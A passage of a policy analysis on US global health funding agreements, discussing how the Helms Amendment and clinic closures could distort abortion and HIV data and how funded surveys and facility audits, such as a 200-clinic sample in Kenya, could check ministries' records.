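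American access to records might affect figures on abortion as well. All seven agreements that Human Rights Watch examined let the United States check compliance with the Helms Amendment, which prohibits US funding of abortion as a method of family planning. Human Rights Watch fears that governments will restrict abortion more than their own laws require, to avoid losing health funding. Clinicians might also stop recording legal abortions, or record complications from unsafe abortions as miscarriages. Nobody has documented this, but it would make unsafe abortion, a major cause of maternal death, harder to measure.

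People can also disappear from the data when their clinic closes. The agreements direct money to governments and mostly leave out the community organisations that had provided HIV care to gay men and sex workers. If these patients are afraid to use public clinics and stop getting tested, recorded infections will fall while actual infections rise.

The agreements contain a possible remedy. Most of the nine that Public Citizen studied provide $10 million for each of two rounds of surveys to measure health outcomes, though Liberia's provides only $1.5 million per round. Survey funding totals about $156 million. If the surveys chose households at random and covered more than the funded diseases, ministries could use them to check their routine data, as many did with the Demographic and Health Surveys.

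The audits could be useful for the same reason. Five percent of 4,000 Kenyan facilities is 200, and a random sample of that size would be large enough to show how far reported totals differ from clinics' own registers. Kenya could ask for audits like these in any new agreement, on condition that the auditors also check illnesses the United States doesn't pay for and give the ministry their results.
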